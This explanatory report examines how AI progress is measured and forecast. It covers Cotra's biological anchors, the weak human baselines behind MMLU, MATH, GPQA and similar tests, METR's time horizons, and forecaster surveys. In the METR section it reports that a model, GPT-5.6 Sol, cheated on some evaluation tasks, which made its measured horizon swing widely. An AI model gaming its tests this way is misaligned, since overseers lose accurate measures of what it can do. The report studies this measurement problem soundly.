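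Another reply to Alexander is that averaging helps only when each estimate is reasonable and the errors are random. If a procedure produces a figure that depends mostly on the nervous systems of worms, its more sensible-looking figures also deserve suspicion, even if the extremes cancel. Alexander isn't sure whether the average came out well because the method works or by luck.

Another reply is that Yudkowsky's new method did arrive, in the form of reasoning models. Reasoning at length helped GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in scale. Defenders of Cotra's model respond that long reasoning soon becomes expensive, so training still matters most over many orders of magnitude. Either way, a model that counts only training computation leaves out the computation used for reasoning, which developers have found worth paying for.

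A third possibility is that social pressure influenced the result. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date seemed respectable again. The evidence for this is weak, because she knew of almost no other studies of algorithmic progress and so had little choice of rate. But her 2022 revision shows that reasonable changes elsewhere in the model could also shorten the forecast by a decade.

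### The brain as a yardstick

This does not settle whether the brain was a good measure of the computing power needed. The forecast date also depends on the assumed growth rate, so the date's accuracy alone cannot show whether the computing requirement was right. One of the assumptions behind the original date has proved wrong, but the date itself could still be right. The world economy is not growing by 20% a year, and someone who takes Cotra's definition literally can still reasonably expect transformative AI in the 2040s or 2050s.

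The individual anchors are easier to test. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year after 2020, matching it with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ operations, ten times the median for the human lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected. The next anchor, a brain-like network with a short horizon, is about a thousand times higher than Grok 4's adjusted figure. At the recent rate of growth, developers would reach it around 2028.

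Alexander thinks the short horizon is already ruled out, because METR's measurements show AI systems completing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns how long a system in training must wait for useful feedback. A model trained mostly to predict the next word may be able to do hours of work, which would, if anything, suggest that short training horizons can produce more capable systems than Cotra expected.

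David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem, which Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on how much computation a particular chip performs per watt. Hardly any of this has to do with the algorithms of 2020, so the same comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

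This matters because the model reduces the requirement every year from 2020 onwards to allow for better algorithms. If the estimate isn't about 2020, there is no reason to start the reductions then. Starting twenty years earlier would reduce the requirement about 250-fold at Cotra's rate of progress, and more than a billionfold at the rate Epoch AI measured. Alexander, who had twice written about the report at length, asked whether everyone had missed this.

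Cotra's reliance on the brain also made her calculation respond oddly to new discoveries. In 2022 DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that developers could get a better model from the same computation by making it smaller and training it on more data. This should bring capable AI closer, but it raised the computing requirement in Cotra's calculation. She fixes the size of the model by reference to the brain, and the new result implied that a model of that size needs more data than she had assumed. The increase makes sense only if a machine has to be as large as a brain. An evolved brain may be large for reasons that don't apply to machines, for example because a person can't live twice as long to get more training data.

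Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that the model had most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out, but thought it could still limit the range of plausible dates. The model has done fairly well as an upper limit, since few forecasters now expect to wait longer than its median. It did less well on early dates, because it gave only an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, which many forecasters now consider about as likely as not.

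Later modellers have mostly kept Cotra's projection of effective compute but stopped using the brain to estimate how much is needed. Crox worked backwards from the share of research that existing systems could automate. Kokotajlo used his own estimate of the requirement. Epoch AI used the same three trends in its forecasting model but took the requirement from its "Direct Approach", which starts from how closely language models of different sizes can imitate human writing.

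## Human scores on written tests

Written tests are a more direct comparison than the brain's computing power, because people and machines can answer the same questions and get scores on the same scale. Charts of rising model scores often show the human baseline as a horizontal line. The line for MMLU is an estimate rather than a measurement, and the one for MATH comes from only six students.

### How MMLU and MATH got their human scores

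Students collected MMLU's 15,908 four-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimated the "expert" score of 89.8% from how well people do on the real exams, rather than by giving experts the test. For example, MMLU's professional medicine section consists of US Medical Licensing Examination questions, and a candidate at the 95th percentile on that exam answers about 87% correctly. Where the researchers had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". The estimate is therefore less precise than the decimal place in 89.8% suggests.

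*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, reports one measured human score. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 got 43.9%, about nine points above the workers and 46 points below the paper's estimate for experts.

A single average also hides how uneven a model can be. Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record in June 2022, had an overall score well below "expert level". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the model scored over 90% in international law, sociology, US foreign policy and high-school government, but did worse than its predecessor in college mathematics and formal logic.

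The human scores for MATH come from six university students, who tried 20 randomly chosen problems in one hour without a calculator (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, one who was indifferent to it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The other two each solved 18, and one of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The student who solved 8 was working on a doctorate, although people sometimes describe the whole group as computer science undergraduates.

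Twenty problems are too few to measure even one person well. By a standard calculation, 18 correct out of 20 is compatible with a long-run success rate between about 70% and 97%, and 8 out of 20 with a rate between about 22% and 61%. The six students averaged 72%, but they differed so much in their training and in how much they liked the subject that their average isn't an estimate for any larger group.

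"Above human level" therefore means different things on the two tests. A model that scores 91% on MMLU has outscored a hypothetical team of strong exam candidates, one per subject, though a specialist might still outscore it in one field. The same score on MATH beats that of an Olympiad champion who had three minutes per problem and no calculator. The champion made only small arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at "theoretically 100%" with enough time. By that standard, no model can score above human level on MATH, because 100% is the maximum.

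Time limits can determine whether humans or models score higher. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes LongBench v2, a test with difficult questions about very long texts. Human experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, and the best model scored 57.7%. The experts would very likely have scored at least as high as the model if they had had a whole day to read.

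### One saturated test after another

MMLU was itself a replacement for earlier language tests. Researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and models beat its human baseline within a year. Beating the baseline on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, took about another year. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that these tests were missing important parts of language understanding, not that models understood language as well as people do. They hoped that MMLU would be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

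| Test | Best score at publication | Human score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 48.9% | 89.8%, estimated for experts | Over 90% |
| MATH (2021) | 6.9% | 40–90%, six students | 94.8% (end of 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 39% | 81.2%, expert validators | 96.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | About 8% | No single figure | 55.5% |

Test builders first tried to keep MMLU useful by making it harder. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and models typically scored 16 to 33% lower on it than on the original. The expert score from MMLU no longer applied, since random guessing now got 10% instead of 25%. Two versions of GPT-4 that had been one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026, the 15 best models all scored 87% or above on MMLU-Pro and were within about four points of each other.

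GPQA has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They are meant to be "Google-proof", so that someone outside the field can't simply look up the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a score of 65% for experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the web and averaged more than 30 minutes per question.

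Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the expert score of 81.2% on this subset, when it scored 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the current record, 96.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores.

At this level, the test can hardly rank models any more. The ten best models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a similar list dated 1 September 2026, scored between 93.2% and 95.5%. That is a difference of four or five questions, which could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had identical scores, although Claude costs 13 times as much for the same amount of text. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

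The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. An automatic check first gave each question to several leading models. A question that needed an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, and after expert review 2,500 questions made up the public exam.

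The low scores at publication were therefore partly due to how the questions were selected. The models would have scored higher if the same specialists had submitted questions without this check, though nobody knows by how much. Later models still improved quickly. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, the best score that year was 38.3%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% by August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

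The reported gap is between models and "the expert human frontier", which means the combined knowledge of all the exam's contributors, each of whom could answer questions from their own field. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. A person who could answer both would be remarkable, and a model that scores 55.5% probably knows more of the exam's material than any individual does.

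Some newer tests have saturated even faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* listed ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles and games, among the kinds of test on which models could still have room to improve. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### One scale for different groups of people

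To compare progress across tests, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score each year by the human baseline. A result of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. Models have passed 100% on MMLU and several older tests of language and image recognition, and they have reached or approached it on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In early 2026 they were still below 100% on OSWorld.

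The chart shows which kinds of task models learned late, but 100% represents a different human standard on each test. On GPQA Diamond it is the average score of expert validators, and on MMLU the standard figure is the estimated score of a team of specialists. For MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and other images, the report uses the score of the best human expert, 88.6%. A Gemini model was 0.4 points below this in February 2026, so it would probably have been well above 100% if compared with an average expert, as on GPQA.

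A model can also score further above 100% when the human baseline is lower. A perfect score is 111% of the human baseline on MMLU and 123% on GPQA Diamond, so a larger lead on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that a model is further ahead of people in any useful sense.

Sources disagree on the human baseline for GPQA Diamond. Stanford HAI uses 81.2%, which puts the 2025 record of 93% at 115% of human level. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, and the expert figure would put the same record at 143%. Both of these lower figures match those for the full set of 448 questions, and at least the non-expert figure can't be right for Diamond. Vals AI explains that Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so non-experts can't have averaged more than 33.3%.

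The selection of questions also makes the experts' 81.2% hard to interpret. The builders chose questions that experts had got right and others had got wrong, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores. If both expert validators had answered every Diamond question correctly, as summaries of the selection rule imply, the expert score would be 100%. Either the rule was looser in practice or the 81.2% includes other answers. Either way, the figure doesn't show how a new group of scientists would do on the same questions.

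### Faulty answer keys and familiar questions

A test can stop being useful well before models reach 100%, because some of its official answers are wrong or open to dispute. Humanity's Last Exam estimates that experts disagree with about 15.4% of its answers, based on reviews of 200-question samples by students from top US universities. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be five points higher or lower. In biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

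If all the disputed answers were wrong, someone who knew everything would score only about 85%. The current record of 55.5% would then be nearly two-thirds of the highest score someone could get through knowledge alone. This calculation is rough because experts who dispute an answer can be mistaken, and the exam includes findings from contributors' own research that outsiders can't easily check.

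Some reported error rates probably make tests look worse than they are. Stanford HAI warns that up to 42% of the questions on widely used tests are invalid. That figure is for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and comes from a study that used statistical patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. The chart labels its values "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the experts found 21 faulty questions among those 50, which is little evidence about the rest of GSM8K.

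Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath gives a more direct figure, coincidentally also 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key lowers every good model's score by roughly the same amount. Such errors distort comparisons with people more than comparisons between models, especially if the human score comes from a different source. For instance, MMLU's expert estimate is based partly on real exams that have their own answer keys, so mistakes in MMLU's key would lower the models' scores but not the estimate.

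A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, which makes it look better. This is particularly likely for MMLU because its questions came from public websites. In 2025, critics accused Meta of training its Llama 4 model on test questions, which the company disputed. Test builders now keep some questions secret to try to prevent such exposure. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for detecting models that do suspiciously well on the public one.

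Practice raises people's scores too, as Cotra said of IQ tests, so earlier exposure to similar questions doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. But a person who has practised on a thousand questions usually has to understand them to remember the answers, while a model may have stored the exact wording. None of the evidence here shows how many points such memorisation adds to a model's score, and it can't explain progress on tests whose questions have stayed private.

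### Human performance is not a limit

Bowman's 2023 survey of language models gave two reasons why they could surpass the people who wrote their training data. The models learn from far more text than anyone could read, so they can combine knowledge that no individual has. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people can often recognize a better answer than they could have written. Bowman noted that models already seemed much better than people at guessing the next word of a text.

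MATH fits this argument well. Models passed the weakest of the six students in June 2022 and the strongest by the end of 2024, and their scores kept rising throughout. If human ability were a natural barrier, progress should have slowed somewhere in that range. Recent gains on GPQA Diamond are smaller, but only because scores are so close to 100%.

Written tests can't fully confirm the argument, though, because people write the answer key, and the best a model can do is match it on every question. A model that answered correctly where the key was wrong would lose points. This is one reason human level can look like a limit on a chart even when it doesn't limit the model.

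Epoch AI concludes that the usual design for a reasoning test is obsolete. That design uses plain-text questions with easily graded answers, which human experts can solve within several hours and machines can't. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features by adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that need human judgement, or choosing problems beyond human experts.

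The last option does not always require grading by hand. A computer can check proposed solutions to some mathematical problems that no person has solved, and it can measure how much faster a model has made a piece of software. If people have already set a record on such a task, the test can continue after a model matches it. The human score gives readers a sense of scale but does not set the maximum.

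A human score can also show that a test is hard, which is how Cotra used the human scores for MMLU and MATH. The score stays fixed, so people can compare models released years apart against a standard they understand. An expert estimate that is off by a few points is still useful for this, as long as nobody treats the exact month in which a model passes it as very important.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

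Some of the most informative comparisons now come from tasks that need no expertise. ClockBench has 720 questions about pictures of 180 analogue clocks. According to Stanford HAI, people read the clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, while the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, did so 50.6% of the time. The sizes of their errors differed even more, with a median of three minutes for people and between one and three hours for models.

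An error of that size suggests that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. In a study in the same report, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock pictures improved on familiar designs but still failed on photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thin hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

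*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects many such tasks. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three slightly altered versions. Four people answered each original, with pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI. The team kept a group only if at least three of the four people answered the original correctly and, for each of the four questions, at least one model from an earlier panel had made a mistake.

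The best models outscored people, even though questions selected like this should favour people. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, while the people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Most human errors were careless. On a question about an event that never happened, in the larger set from which the team chose the final questions, three of four people named a real treaty.

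Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether models get easy questions right every time. They ran each model six times on every question. A model's score for a group is the probability that four of the six runs, drawn at random for each of the four questions, would all be correct. If c of the six runs on one question were correct, the probability for that question is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of n. The score for the group is the product of these probabilities for its four questions. This is a severe standard. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 has a success rate of 96%, but its score for that group is only 5/15, or one-third. The five best models averaged 86% across all the groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%.

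This matters to anyone who wants to leave a machine unsupervised on a simple task, but it doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. There is no human score to compare with the 86%, because nobody asked the people to answer 16 times in a row. If they had a 90.8% chance of being right each time, independently of their other answers, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who understands a question usually answers it correctly again.

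People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and on following precise rules, while models showed the reverse order. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for models. The human and model scores cover somewhat different questions, but the five models used to write the test showed the same reversed order on all the original candidate questions.

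Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 in vision. Another language model classified the errors, and a second one that repeated the work attributed 72% of them to vision.

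Epoch AI doubts that trick questions matter much in practice. It compares models' mistakes on them to human cognitive biases, and expects models to notice most of these mistakes during longer tasks. That may be true of riddles with a changed detail, which caused only about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The argument is less convincing for images, because a model that misreads a picture may misread it again when it checks. In a small experiment, Epoch AI laid out the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instructions, and asked them to identify the step where each part first appears. The best models were right only about 40% of the time.

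These gaps may close as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score was only eight points lower on questions with pictures than on text alone, while for some other models the difference was over 40 points. Several newer models have come out since the clock tests were run. But these tests show where models are still weak, which an overall comparison with experts would not.

### What a human score should come with

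Readers can interpret a human score only if they know who took the test. *Soohak* (2026), a set of difficult mathematics problems, sets a good example by describing its participants. Five teams of five people, ranging from students with Olympiad medals to researchers with doctorates, tried 79 of the problems. The strongest team consisted of mathematics students with Olympiad experience rather than researchers, so "expert" would have described the standard poorly. Only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more problems than all the teams combined. The combined score is a harder standard than any single person's score, and readers need to know which one a chart uses.

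When a test uses few people or questions, chance can noticeably shift the human score. Testing six students on 20 problems was enough to show that MATH is hard for many educated people, but not to tell whether a model that scored 85% was better than an Olympiad champion. A careful baseline would include a margin of error for the human scores, as most tests now do for model scores.

A comparison should give people and models the same time and tools, or at least state what each had. GPQA's non-experts could search the web, while the students who took MATH couldn't use a calculator. Running code raised GPT-4's score on MATH considerably, and a computer would probably have helped the students too. Pay also affects scores. Online workers who earn a fixed amount per question have little reason to think for long, which may partly explain the 34.5% on MMLU. A prize for correct answers might have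 raised their score.

The spread of human scores matters as much as the average. On MATH, models passed the human average of 72% around the middle of 2023. They had overtaken one doctoral student a year earlier, and they overtook an Olympiad champion up to a year and a half later. A forecaster with only the average would have a single date for when models reached human level.

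## Human working time as a measure of ability

Once a model beats the human score on a test, that score is little help in judging newer models. METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task can take a skilled person before an AI system becomes unlikely to complete it. This measure has no fixed human score to beat. The time horizon could be two minutes or two weeks, so the same scale can in principle describe both weak and very strong systems.

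### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it hires generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

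A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The AI system attempts every task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that relates success to task length. By the formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

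p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which success is 80% gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes, reports that METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These numbers imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

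If a system had the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task takes a person, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's actual 80% horizon is shorter, probably because tasks that take people the same time differ so much in how hard they are for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems struggle with some spatial puzzles that people find simple, and quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time.

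### How fast the horizon has grown

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, they expected that within five years AI systems could do many tasks that take people a month.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a system could cheat, and this brought the total from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both sets of estimates for the 50% horizon, in minutes:

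| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Confidence interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

On the revised tasks, the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. From 2023 onwards, the horizon doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the original tasks. The starting year matters even more. The doubling time is 196 days for a trend line that starts in 2019 and 89 days for one that starts in 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one.

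The growth rate is still more reliable than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks that some people fail look easier than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR had consistently hired people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

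An error that changes every task's time by the same factor makes little difference to a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it shifts the date of any given horizon by about five months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the harder tasks would look too short relative to the easier ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

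A doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how human time relates to difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

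This could explain some of the apparent acceleration, because models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly above that stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon 5.3 times as long, a doubling about every 113 days. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, both with wide intervals.

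### The shortage of long tasks

Critics of the measure often point out that METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 revised tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or more.

In early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes most of the long tasks, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but has little evidence of where success drops to half. One or two more failures could change the estimate by many hours.

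Cheating causes even larger differences in the estimated horizon. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR acknowledges the shortage of long tasks. It warns readers about values above 16 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less and that it had to build new ones. This led to a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra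 and other recent models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

Human working time is harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing five professionals on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of paid work, and some may fail. The tasks that METR added in November have estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So although the scale has no upper limit, a horizon of a week depends largely on someone's judgement of how long people would take.

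### Comparing the finished work

RE-Bench, which METR also built, compares the quality of results instead of the length of tasks. It has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each starts with working code that the AI system or person has to improve. Because the problems use different measures of performance, METR converts the scores to a common scale on which the starting code gets 0 and the human experts' result gets 1.

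Scores can go above 1. Epoch AI calculates that the highest possible average is about 1.82, using estimated limits for each problem. The best AI score was 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, which Gemini 3 Pro reached on five of the seven problems. This means the model improved the code 13% more than the experts did on average, though it may have done worse than them on some problems. RE-Bench also doesn't test choosing a problem or keeping track of several projects at once, which are both part of research.

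A more demanding comparison uses work that an employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the models met it, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The test favors employees, who know what their organization wants, and it covers only one research group's work. But months earlier the models had passed the experts' level on automatically scored tasks, so the kind of task evidently matters a great deal.

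### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks, including RE-Bench, at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents came from the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Ajeya Cotra finished third.

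| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

AI Digest's forecasters did far better than Hypermind's had in 2021. Hypermind's forecasters had anticipated only about 13% of the improvement on MATH that occurred by June 2022. The median AI Digest forecaster anticipated 57% of the year's improvement on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, and nearly all of it on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, forecasters expected more improvement than occurred.

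The forecasters' written reasons explain some of the errors. On Cybench, some emphasized how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because these might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to work hard on a benchmark that featured prominently in company announcements, and noted that scores often rise quickly towards the ceiling once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and doesn't know why scores stopped near 81%. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems.

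The respondents' belief in fast progress does not seem to explain this record. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence only after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as the rest, and if anything slightly better. Someone can expect high scores and still think that general intelligence is far off, because scores may be a poor guide to it. The respondents also had an easier task than Hypermind's forecasters, because they were predicting only a year ahead and had far more past results to learn from.

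The forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their current rate of income projected over a year) was $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was already about $6.4 billion.

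A better starting figure would not have been enough to correct the revenue forecasts. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Good forecasts of benchmark scores therefore didn't lead to good forecasts of revenue or public concern.

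### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same forecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The questions range from scientific milestones, such as the solution of a famous mathematical problem, to the arrival of AGI.

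The panel can ask the same people a question again, so a change in their answers is better evidence that they changed their minds than a difference between two AI Impacts surveys. In summer 2025, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. When 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered again in spring 2026, the average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

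The spring survey (20 April to 11 May 2026) also asked about METR's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours for the best model at the time.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress experts had expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

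The experts' two medians also imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend. But going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years, roughly. The median expert seems to have extended the trend for eight months and then expected it to slow sharply. Some may have had good reasons to expect this, such as the rising cost of training, or eight hours may simply have seemed like a lot.

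The trend itself gives a much earlier date. From 3.1 to 8 hours is log₂(8 / 3.1), or about 1.37 doublings. METR's published doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but it finds very similar trends at 80%. Starting from 8 May 2026, they give these dates:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Late January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Early November 2026 |
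| 2024 | 89 days | Early September 2026 |

For the experts' median to be right, progress would have to slow abruptly to about a fifth of the slowest of these rates. Nothing reported since May suggests that it has. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. This estimate is only an inference from GPT-5's curve, and the November tasks differ from those behind the forecasts. Still, the 3.4 hours that experts expected for December 2026 was very probably too low, and the 80% horizon seems likely to reach 8 hours about three years before their median date.

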